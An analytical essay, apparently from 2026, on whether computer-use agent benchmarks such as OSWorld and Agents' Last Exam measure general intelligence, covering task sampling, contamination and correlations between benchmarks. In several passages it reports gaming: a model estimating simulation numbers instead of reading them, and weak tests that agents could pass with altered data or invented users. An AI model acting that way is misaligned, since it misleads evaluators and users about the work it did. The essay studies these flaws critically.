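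*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026) applies this idea to AI. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, of Carnegie Mellon University, wrote programs that show a physical space on a screen, with controls for moving through it or marking objects in it. Their agent ran on two versions of Gemini Flash and could send up to 16 mouse or keyboard inputs between screenshots. They entered the agent in four competitions.

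| Competition | Task | Place | Agent's score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | Follow directions through a 3D scene | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 |
| DialNav | Find a destination by talking to a guide | 3rd | 65.3 | Not listed |
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a 3D scan needed for an action | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the objects in a video that fit a description | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 |

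All scores are out of 100, but they measure different things. In VLNVerse, the agent succeeded if it stopped within three metres of the target. The DialNav score is the share of attempts in which the agent reached the destination. In OpenSUN3D, the agent had to mark something like a drawer handle, and a marked region counted as correct only if it overlapped enough with the right one. The agent won with only 25.9, without mastering the task. The MeViSv2 score combines how accurately the agent marked the objects with how well it recognised whether any object fitted the description.

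Other models did part of the work. In the video task, the agent clicked on an object, and a model called SAM3 outlined it and tracked it through the video. In OpenSUN3D, one model turned the agent's clicks into 3D regions, and another, trained on data from the same collection as the competition's tasks, suggested regions to choose from. The agent still had to explore the scene, pick a target and decide whether the result was right.

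Aggarwal and Welleck also let the models give the same commands as text instead of using the screen. Once someone had built the software, the choice between screen and text made little difference. On a subset of tasks from each competition, the two methods scored within four points of each other, and using the screen scored higher in two of the four competitions.

The results are good evidence that software can present problems of perception and navigation in physical spaces, and that a general computer-use agent can handle some of them well. They don't show physical competence, because no robot took part. When the agent pressed a key to move forward, the program moved the camera. The agent didn't have to balance, judge how hard to grip something, or react before a falling cup hit the floor. Stopping within three metres is enough to find the kitchen but not to pick up a mug. Rivière and Denain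 make a similar point about real robots, which can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass.

In a separate experiment, Aggarwal and Welleck tested control of robot arms, but only in simulation. They trained a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks in which a pair of arms handled a gift box. The model wrote the arms' movements as text and succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 59% for π0.5, a model designed for robots. With 1,000 test cases, the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. The result is some evidence that one kind of model could both operate computers and control robots, but the model learned from demonstrations of these particular tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that writing every movement as text would be slower for a humanoid robot, which has many more motors.

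*Robo-Harness K1* (2026) comes closer to the coffee test. It gives a general-purpose model software tools for seeing through a robot's cameras and moving its arm. The system succeeded in 53 of 240 attempts across 24 simulated tasks, and in 2 of 30 attempts on the three tasks that involved preparing coffee. It failed all ten attempts each at setting up the mug and pressing the coffee machine's button. By contrast, two of the leading agents in Artificial Analysis's office tests lost no points through misplaced clicks.

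## Whether a sample of tasks can stand for the whole

The sampling premise is that a feasible set of tasks represents everything a general intelligence should be able to do. OSWorld has 369 tasks and OSWorld 2.0 has 108, so a small number of results must represent a very wide range of work.

### What a representative sample requires

A pollster starts with a list of voters, picks names at random and asks those people how they will vote. To sample computer tasks in the same way, a tester would need a list of all of them and a rule for how much each one counts. If the tasks fall into different kinds, the tester wants to know

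$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the agent's success rate on tasks of kind $k$, and $w_k$ is that kind's share of the whole. If the tester draws $n$ tasks at random in these proportions, the success rate on the sample estimates $p$ with a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 108 tasks and a success rate of 44%, the 95% margin of error is about nine points in either direction.

That margin covers only chance in which tasks were drawn, not the kinds of task that the tester could never have drawn. If the sample comes from a share $c$ of the whole, and the agent succeeds on a fraction $s$ of it, the overall success rate could be anywhere from $cs$ to $cs + (1-c)$. For their benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) divided professional computer work into 55 fields and, with a language model's help, matched OSWorld's applications to five of them. If all 55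 fields counted equally, an agent that scored 86% on OSWorld could have an overall success rate anywhere from 8% to 99%. Nobody expects either extreme, but narrowing the range requires a reason to think that an agent that is good with spreadsheets is also good at, say, laying out circuit boards.

Even a random sample can miss rare tasks. If 1% of all tasks are of one unusual kind, a random sample of 108 has a $0.99^{108} \approx 34\%$ chance of containing none of them. Missing them hardly affects an estimate of the agent's average success. It matters more for a test of general intelligence, which includes the ability to do unfamiliar tasks, because a record of what people usually do on computers contains few such tasks.

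### Why there is no list to draw from

Nobody has a list of all computer tasks, partly because it is unclear what counts as one task. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same activity becomes a different job when the materials, tools or role change. Someone who reviews a grant from a folder of selected documents has a different job from someone who must first find the evidence in an archive. Listing these as one task would hide a large difference in difficulty, but listing every variation separately would make the list endless.

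O*NET, the US database of occupations, is the closest thing to a list of computer tasks. Hua and colleagues grouped its task descriptions into 18 activities, such as analysis and record-keeping. But O*NET covers paid work, so it leaves out personal tasks such as planning a holiday or editing a family video. Hua and colleagues also warn that a benchmark may be named after a whole profession but sample only a small part of it.

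A tester with a complete list of tasks would still have to decide how much each one counts. If every occurrence of a task counted equally, much of the test would consist of actions like opening messages. Weighting by wages would favor the tasks that well-paid people do. Both are reasonable ways to estimate how useful an agent would be at work, but neither is obviously right for measuring general intelligence, since a rare and difficult task may be more informative than a common one.

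Many tasks are also confidential. *OSWorld 2.0* explains that people rarely publish complete professional workflows, which often involve sensitive data or a company's own tools. Public material is mostly introductory tutorials and questions about isolated problems, which makes long, valuable jobs the hardest to find.

### How three benchmarks chose their tasks

The first OSWorld took most of its tasks from forums, tutorials and video courses. People usually post on a forum when they get stuck on a particular step, such as changing the background of a slide. They don't ask how to do things they already know, and they can't share their employer's accounts. A sample drawn from these sources is therefore likely to contain too many short, awkward operations and too few complete jobs.

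A small group of trained annotators devised about 90% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. They learned about each field by watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software, then drafted tasks based on online discussions and their own experience. The team also interviewed practitioners, which produced good tasks but was expensive. Few tasks from questionnaires were kept, because respondents found it hard to judge how complex a task should be and rarely supplied missing details. The resulting tasks are much longer than those from the forums, but most reflect a few annotators' idea of professional work.

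XLANG Lab and its collaborators estimated afterwards how much of the economy the tasks resemble. They matched tasks to families of occupations and used total wages in those occupations as a rough measure of economic value. Document preparation accounts for 23.8% of the value represented, software and databases for 17.8%, and finance and operations analysis for 16.3%. Research, education and creative production together make up more than 40% of the tasks. The tasks therefore resemble several kinds of valuable work, but they may not be typical of each kind, since nobody drew them at random.

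Sun and colleagues instead started from O*NET, a US database of occupations. They had a language model read 1,016 entries and pick out the occupations whose work produces checkable results on a computer. That left 117 occupations, or about 13% of the 867 in the US classification that O*NET is built on. They grouped the work of these occupations into 51 fields and added four newer fields. They then asked more than 250 experts for completed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The collection had reached 1,490 tasks when the paper appeared, and 323 of those were still awaiting a final check.

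One of these tasks involves moulding plastic parts. The agent has to open a prepared project in Moldex3D, a professional simulation program, enter the settings for four stages of the process, run the simulation, and report results such as the pressure and the cycle time. The evaluator compares each number with a hidden reference and allows a difference of 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 navigated the program and submitted a results file, but it estimated some of the numbers instead of reading them from a finished simulation. It scored 0.476 out of 1.

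This method gives every one of the 55 fields at least one task, while 16 earlier benchmarks together missed 13 of the fields. But it introduces selection effects. A task must have a result that the evaluator can check, so Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a request to reproduce an existing game. Much professional work is more like the first request. The experts could also submit only projects that someone had finished.

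The number of tasks in each field is not proportional to the field's share of the economy either. The current public set, described on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page, has 122 tasks, including 26 from the physical and life sciences and 2 from law. Science may be so well represented because most of the affiliations that contributors list are universities.

OpenAI's GDPval instead selects tasks by economic sector. *DAYJOB* (2026) describes it as having 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Choosing sectors this way gives a clear reason for including each occupation but excludes smaller sectors, and Sun and colleagues found that GDPval covers only 16 of their 55 fields.

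Representative tasks are not enough if the evaluator checks only part of the work. Hua and colleagues examined 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In 13 of them, an agent could alter the data it was supposed to preserve and still pass every test. Another kind of gap appears in a task that requires a script to upload a list of users. An agent could upload a list of invented people and pass every test, because the tests check only that the script runs and that the uploaded file is in the right place and not empty.

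### Current results on Agents' Last Exam

In June 2026, the best configuration that Sun and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, passed 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the 38 hardest. On the later version with 122 tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November with a pass rate of 45.9% and a partial score of 77.4%. By 5 December, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page listed GPT-6.2 Astra first on Agents' Last Exam with 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%. The three pass rates on that page differ by about one task, so their order means very little.

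The two versions show how much a score can depend on the sample. GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% of about 150 tasks in the first version, archived on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, and 42.6% of 122 tasks in the second, using the same harness. It passed roughly 50 tasks each time. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 38.2% to 43.4%. Someone who saw only the percentages could mistake the change of tasks for an improvement in the models.

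Partial scores and pass rates are also easy to confuse. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists a result of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which matches the partial score on the first version, not the pass rate of 34.2%.

Averages over all 55 fields hide large differences between fields. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 earned partial scores of roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but less than 25% in education. Weighting the tasks by the number of people employed in each field could change the overall score considerably.

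To check how well the public tasks represent the full collection, Sun and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on all of it. The model's pass rates by field on the public tasks and the full collection correlated at 0.89. The public tasks are therefore a good guide to which fields in the collection are difficult, although they are harder on average than the full collection because they include all of its hardest tier. The comparison can't show whether the collection itself is typical of professional work.

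### The score record on OSWorld

Xie and colleagues reported a best score of 12.24% on OSWorld in 2024. For the repaired version, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that the OSWorld team has checked. The table lists some of the successive record scores.

| Date | Best score so far | How the agent worked |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.2% | On the original tasks, before the repair |
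| August 2025 | 60.8% | Could run code as well as use the screen |
| October 2025 | 69.9% | The same, choosing among ten attempts at each task |
| December 2025 | 72.6% | The same, choosing among ten attempts at each task |
| May 2026 | 83.6% | Could run code as well as use the screen |
| July 2026 | 90.2% | Could run code as well as use the screen |

In December 2025, an agent passed the human score of 72.36% for the first time. It did so by a margin of less than one task, and it had ten attempts at each task, while the students had one. In February 2026, another agent reached 74.5% with a single attempt per task. Among models without code tools or other additions, the best score rose from 43.9% in July 2025 to 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. Most of these results come from a single run.

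OSWorld is now close to saturation, where top scores are too near the maximum for a test to distinguish between systems. Some of its tasks and evaluators are faulty, so the remaining failures include both real weaknesses in the systems and errors in the test.

### The score record on OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Reported results have since more than doubled, but often under different conditions. For example, Steel.dev notes that the run for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, used modified tasks and modified grading. The table combines Steel.dev's records with those on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

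| Model | Completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Official run, June release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Also listed by Snorkel AI, release not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Developer's run in its own harness, August release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Developer's run, modified tasks and grading |
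| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | Developer's run, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | Developer's best of three runs, offline tasks only |

None of these rows can be compared directly with all the others. Claude Opus 5's own completion rates are 13 points apart. The offline tasks are the subset that works without an Internet connection, so a model's score on them may differ from its score on the full set. As of 5 December, the page had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5.

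The step limit also affects scores. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports partial scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 with a limit of 150 steps, and 49.5% and 49.1% with a limit of 500. GPT-5.5 could send several commands per step and Opus only one, so the shorter limit mainly favored agents that needed fewer steps.

### Easier tasks or better agents?

Testing the same model on two benchmarks is one way to separate the difficulty of the tasks from the ability of the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the old benchmark and 20.6% on the new one, which has longer tasks and stricter scoring. The stricter scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because even with partial credit the model scored only 54.8% on the new benchmark.

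Task length matters. XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take longer than 163 minutes. Even the shorter tasks were therefore much harder than those in the original OSWorld. The original tasks were too easy to represent computer work in general, although they were hard enough in 2024 to show how poorly agents performed.

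Agents improved quickly while the tasks stayed roughly the same. The best score of a model using only the screen almost doubled in a year on the repaired OSWorld. On the first version of Agents' Last Exam, the best pass rate rose from 24.0% in June to 38.2% with Claude Opus 5.5. So although the first sample was too easy, agents also became much better at the kinds of work in these benchmarks.

Some models improved much more on the old tasks than on the new ones. The following table compares four models' OSWorld-Verified scores, as reported by Yutori, with their results in *OSWorld 2.0*. The OSWorld-Verified scores differ by only about three points.

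| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last of the four models on OSWorld, but its partial score on the new benchmark was almost twice the others'. The settings differed, since Qwen ran without extended reasoning and MiniMax's answers were capped at a shorter length. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that OSWorld represented computer work well. Anyone who chose among the four by OSWorld score would have picked one of the weaker models for long tasks.

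Sonnet may have skills that short tasks don't require, such as keeping track of a long job. It's also possible that the other developers trained their models more heavily on tasks like OSWorld's. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### When a benchmark becomes a target

A benchmark score is a proxy, and people judged by a proxy have a reason to raise it in the easiest way available. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A school judged by exam results can teach the whole subject or drill its pupils on past papers, and drilling may take less effort.

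A simple model shows how this weakens a benchmark. Let an agent's score be $S = G + P$, where $G$ is its ability across all tasks and $P$ is the extra skill it gained by practising for this benchmark. If $G$ and $P$ vary independently between agents, with standard deviations $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_P$, the correlation between score and ability is

$$\frac{\sigma_G}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_P^2}}$$

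The correlation can differ even when the benchmark's tasks are the same. If no developer has practised for the test, $\sigma_P$ is zero and the correlation is 1. It is 0.89 if practice varies half as much as ability, and 0.45 if practice varies twice as much.

Holo3, which Yutori lists as a specialized model, is a possible example. It has 35 billion parameters and scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified in April 2026, well above Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its developer built it to operate computers, so the result is legitimate, but it shows that an agent can do very well on OSWorld without being one of the strongest general models.

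Contamination is a more direct problem. If a model's training data includes the tasks or their solutions, the model can reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the task. XLANG Lab and its collaborators published OSWorld 2.0's tasks with recordings of agents attempting them, which lets other researchers check the evaluators, but a developer could also train on the recordings. Even without training on a benchmark, a developer can tune a model to it by building several versions and releasing the one that scores best. OSWorld 2.0 quickly became important enough to give developers a reason to do this. Snorkel AI reports that Anthropic was already using it to evaluate Claude Fable 5.1 at the model's launch, about two months after the benchmark appeared.

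Sun and colleagues try to limit contamination by keeping about 90% of their tasks private. They plan to replace some public tasks with private ones roughly every six months. But outsiders can't inspect the private tasks for errors like those reviewers found in OSWorld. Testers who run a commercial model also have to send the tasks to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them.

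Rotation works less well when the new tasks closely resemble the old ones. The 1,490 tasks come from 960 workflows. In one workflow, the agent prepares instructions for a cutting machine, and 18 tasks use the same evaluator with different workpieces. An agent trained on one of these tasks may do much better on the others, even if it has never seen their workpieces.

Sun and colleagues want developers to aim at their benchmark. They argue that AI tends to progress quickly in a field once it has a widely used test with checkable results, as happened with image recognition after ImageNet. They recommend their easiest tier for competition and rapid development. This makes sense if the aim is to make agents useful in the benchmark's 55 fields, because agents get better at professional work by practising it. But as developers succeed, the score becomes weaker evidence of what agents can do outside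 those fields.

### Training on enough varied tasks

Despite Goodhart's law, practice can build general skills. Someone who has learned ten programs usually finds the eleventh easier. If an agent trains on enough different tasks, memorising each solution should eventually become less efficient than learning what the tasks have in common. OpenAI hoped for much the same result with Universe in 2016.

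Developers can now try this on a much larger scale, because software can generate tasks and environments. *Gym-Anything* (2026), by Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, proposes to turn any software into an environment for agents. WebForge, described earlier, builds small websites together with tasks to do on them. With enough generated environments, developers no longer depend on a few hundred published tasks and can leave the benchmark's tasks out of training.

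Generated tasks are also a sample, and may have their own faults. When XLANG Lab and its collaborators asked a language model to propose tasks for OSWorld 2.0, it quickly produced many, but the files were often unrealistic, the workflows strung together unrelated operations, and the designs overlooked other valid solutions, so agents might be able to exploit the scoring. Training on a million tasks like these could teach an agent to handle short, tidy problems and still leave it unprepared for ordinary office work. Better generators may avoid these faults, but a large number of tasks is not evidence that they do.

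Sun and colleagues suggest that agents do better in fields close to programming partly because their training includes many more tasks from those fields. If so, a developer could raise an agent's education scores by generating more education tasks for training. That would make the agent more capable, but it would not show how well the agent would perform in a field that nobody had thought to include.

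Testing an agent on tasks unlike those it practised is therefore the way to tell whether training has produced general ability or a large collection of separate skills. Giving the agent new files for a familiar workflow is a weak test. A stronger one would use an entire program or profession that was left out of training. Outsiders can rarely run such a test, because developers seldom publish a full list of their training environments.

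### Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Tasks are harder to practise for if they are kept secret until the test begins. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter published in January 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test. He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and objects that companies usually apply a much lower standard when they claim it is near.

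In the test, the subject is either a computer or a skilled professional, and gets a machine with Internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls while receiving feedback. Ng compares the work to that of a remote employee without a webcam. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

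Alan Turing's original test required a machine to pass for human in a written conversation. Ng recalls that the Loebner Prize, a competition based on it, rewarded programs for imitating human typing errors. Ng's version measures a machine's work instead of its ability to deceive, but the judge can still ask for anything.

This freedom removes a serious fault of fixed benchmarks. Ng says developers tune their models to such benchmarks, at least indirectly, but a developer who doesn't know whether the job will involve insurance claims or sheet music has to prepare for both. Even a few trials can have this effect, just as students revise a whole course for an exam with only five questions. The training period also tests whether the subject can learn a job, which OSWorld's separate tasks do not.

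However, the sample now depends on the judge. Judges will probably choose jobs that they understand, can explain in a few hours and know how to assess, which favours call-centre work over theoretical physics. A judge who wants to expose a weakness could choose jobs that machines are known to do badly. This is a good way to find evidence against general intelligence, but the resulting success rate would not estimate how well the agent does ordinary work. Ng does not specify how to choose judges, or whether they should know which subject is the machine, although knowing this may change how they mark the same work.

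The small number of trials is another problem. If a system passed nine of ten jobs drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 56% to almost 100%. More trials would take much more work. With 20 jobs of three eight-hour days each, the human subjects alone would need 480 hours. The judges would also have to design new jobs for later competitions, because developers could practise on the old ones.

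Automated benchmarks reproduce parts of the design at lower cost. *Continual Learning Exam* gives agents sequences of five assignments to test whether they can use earlier experience in later work. It also describes ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day workflows in which services such as mail can change between the agent's turns. Both can run many more trials than a human judge could, but their builders fix the tasks in advance, which brings back the problem Ng wanted to avoid.

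Ng's letter suggests that a competition might be held, but gives no date, judges or entrants and reports no results. Organisers could reduce the influence of the judges' preferences by drawing an occupation at random from O*NET and asking someone who works in it to design the job. They would still have to skip occupations that can't be done from a computer, and the draw would leave out work that nobody is yet paid to do.

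## Whether success on computer tasks shows a general ability

The carry-over premise is that the abilities an agent uses to succeed on a sample of computer tasks also help it in the rest of the domain. If so, models that are good at computer tasks should also tend to be good at other intellectual work. Scores on different AI benchmarks do tend to correlate, but there are several possible reasons for this.

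### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. A correlation, $r$, measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they show no tendency to rise and fall together.

When many tests correlate, one number per test-taker can summarise much of the variation. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that does this best, called the first component. If $K$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component weights them equally and accounts for

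$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

of the variation. For five tests, this share is 20% if $r$ is 0, 60% if it is 0.5 and 92% if it is 0.9. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Psychologists speak of a general factor when every test has a positive weight and the share is large.

A general factor summarises scores without explaining them. Spearman thought it reflected a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. In 1916 Thomson proposed instead that tests correlate because each draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use. Both theories fit the same correlations, but Spearman's implies that a high score on computer tasks should be a good sign for every other kind of intellectual work, while Thomson's implies this only for work that needs many of the same small abilities.

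### Where computer use fits in

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

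Computer use fits this pattern less well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3, applies principal component analysis to the scores behind an index of 39 benchmarks. The first component accounts for about half the variation. Twelve benchmarks, mostly tests of science, mathematics and programming, carry 80% of its weight, and OSWorld is not among them.

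OSWorld and OSUniverse, another test of computer use, have among the largest weights in the second component. Models score high on this component if they are good at agent tasks but relatively poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was at the bottom. The analysis attributes this to Anthropic's focus on agents that write code. If so, skill with computers depends partly on what a developer chose to train, as well as on the model's general ability.

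However, the second component is only borderline significant, and many of the scores used to calculate it are estimates. Few models have scores on every test, so the author filled in the missing ones using the most similar entries in the data.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' results on short, cheap questions can predict how well they will do as agents. It uses scores for 14 models on 19 ordinary benchmarks, with nearly 60,000 questions in all, and on four agent benchmarks, three of which involve software engineering. For each agent benchmark, the method picks a small set of questions whose results best match the agent scores, then fits a formula that predicts the agent scores from those results. Song and colleagues tested the method on models they had left out of the fitting.

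With 100 questions, the predictions were off by less than four percentage points on average. They were also correct about which of two models was better about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Running the questions cost less than 1% as much as running the agents.

This is good evidence that abilities that don't require a model to act as an agent can predict its success as one. But none of the four targets requires an agent to operate a desktop, so the result may not extend to OSWorld. The selected questions also may not test the abilities that agents use. With 60,000 questions and only 14 models, the program could find many questions that newer models answer correctly and older ones don't. Such questions would predict success on almost any benchmark where newer models do better.

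### Unrelated skills that improve together

Newer models usually do better than older ones at everything, and large models usually do better than small ones. These trends alone can make unrelated skills correlate. Suppose four models appear each year, and each takes a mathematics test and a spreadsheet test. The table gives the mathematics score first.

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
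|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25, 25 | 25, 15 | 15, 25 | 15, 15 |
| 2025 | 55, 55 | 55, 45 | 45, 55 | 45, 45 |
| 2026 | 85, 85 | 85, 75 | 75, 85 | 75, 75 |

Within any one year, the correlation is exactly zero. Of the two models that are better at mathematics, one is good with spreadsheets and the other isn't. Across all twelve models, the correlation depends on how much the yearly averages vary compared with the models within a year. The averages are 20, 50 and 80, with a variance of 600, and the variance within each year is 25. The correlation is therefore

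$$r = \frac{600}{600+25} = 0.96$$

and a single component would account for 98% of the variation. A researcher who saw only the twelve pairs of scores might conclude that the two tests measure the same ability. But a developer who improved a model's mathematics and forgot about spreadsheets would break the pattern at once.

Krakauer tried to correct for this in real data, using 19 models that had scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77%, and the average correlation was 0.71. Release dates therefore explain part of the general factor in these five benchmarks, but far from all of it.

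The correction doesn't remove the effect of model size, because a laboratory may release a large and a small model on the same day. It may also remove some real general ability. If one underlying ability had improved by 30 points a year and raised both scores in the table, the yearly averages would be the same, and subtracting them would remove the evidence of that ability.

Krakauer also found that the general factor weakened over time. Across four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those since September 2024. Krakauer links the change to models trained specifically to reason. But the later group has only four models, and they are more alike in overall ability than models from several years would be, which also lowers correlations.

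Another of Krakauer's arguments is weaker. After the first component was removed, most of the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as hidden specialisation. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. This constraint alone would produce an average correlation near −0.25.

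Earlier studies disagreed even about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another that year found one.

Epoch AI describes two situations that could produce the same correlations. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each. Computer scores would then correlate with scores on other popular tasks but would be a poor guide to work that no developer had trained for. The author considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent case. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though such training could also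 carry over to other tasks.

### Computer use behind mathematics and programming

METR, an organisation that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, compares different kinds of work through time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The usual formula for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

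$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}}$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measures time horizons on nine benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, competition mathematics and programming. On the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other domains. This is consistent with the growth rate in software, where horizons were doubling about every four months, because a 50-fold increase takes between five and six doublings.

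METR had only total scores for OSWorld, so it assumed that $\beta$ was 0.6, as in its software tests. With that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If success on computer tasks depends less on length, the estimated horizon could be very inaccurate.

Even a rough 50-fold gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that one ability determines success at every task. Trouble with clicking may partly explain the gap. METR notes that the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of sampled failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, although this may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the page's code. If a model understands a task but can't click the right button, its score on computer tasks understates its general ability. Once clicking improves, scores can rise very quickly without any improvement in reasoning.

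The gap between AI performance on software tasks and on other computer tasks had not clearly closed by mid-2026. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its software tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed less than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR had not published horizons for these two models and OSWorld 2.0's scoring is unusually strict.

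### When people choose the tasks

Success can also fail to carry over from some computer tasks to others. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let people write their own tasks instead of using a fixed list. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical virtual machines, and the person watched both recordings, judged whether each agent had succeeded, and chose the better one. After removing unsuitable submissions, the researchers had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people, covering 12 agents.

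They turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A difference of $d$ points means the higher-rated agent should win with probability $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. Claude Sonnet 4 came first, with 1,167 points. CoAct-1, which could write code as well as use the screen, had a reported record score of 60.1% on the repaired OSWorld, but came fifth with 1,043 points. At a difference of 124 points, people would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to CoAct-1 about two times in three.

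CoAct-1 did well on technical tasks such as fixing code. On more general tasks it often chose the wrong tool, and the errors didn't show on the screen. Its successful attempts took about three steps on average, which suggests it was very good at jobs a short program could finish. Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld's tasks and found many such jobs.

Wang and colleagues then divided 1,000 of the tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't, and rated the agents separately on each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led both groups, but the order below it changed, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's than on the others. This comparison tests whether skills carry over more directly than the overall ranking does, because the same people judged both groups in the same way. Some agents' skills clearly carried over less well to unfamiliar kinds of task than others' did.

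The votes measure more than ability. People sometimes preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request and tried to correct itself, and agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes. Claude Sonnet 4 also led the comparable agents on OSWorld, so the vote ranking did not completely reverse the OSWorld ranking.

The general models among the 12 did surprisingly badly. GPT-5 completed 34.3% of its tasks correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11.8%, compared with 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. In 2025, a model could be excellent at science questions and still be poor at operating a computer. By September 2026 this had changed, at least on short tasks. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reported average scores of 91.6% on OSWorld for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scores could mean either that general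 abilities had begun to carry over to computer use or that developers had started to train for it.

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rates breadth separately from independence because a single average can't show how widely an agent's skill extends. An agent is narrow if it can handle one situation, such as managing a calendar, and general if it succeeds across most of six areas, including work, study and entertainment. Independence ranges from making single clicks to coordinating a whole project. An agent can be broad but need constant supervision, or work alone for hours but only on one kind of job.

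### Tasks that people find easy

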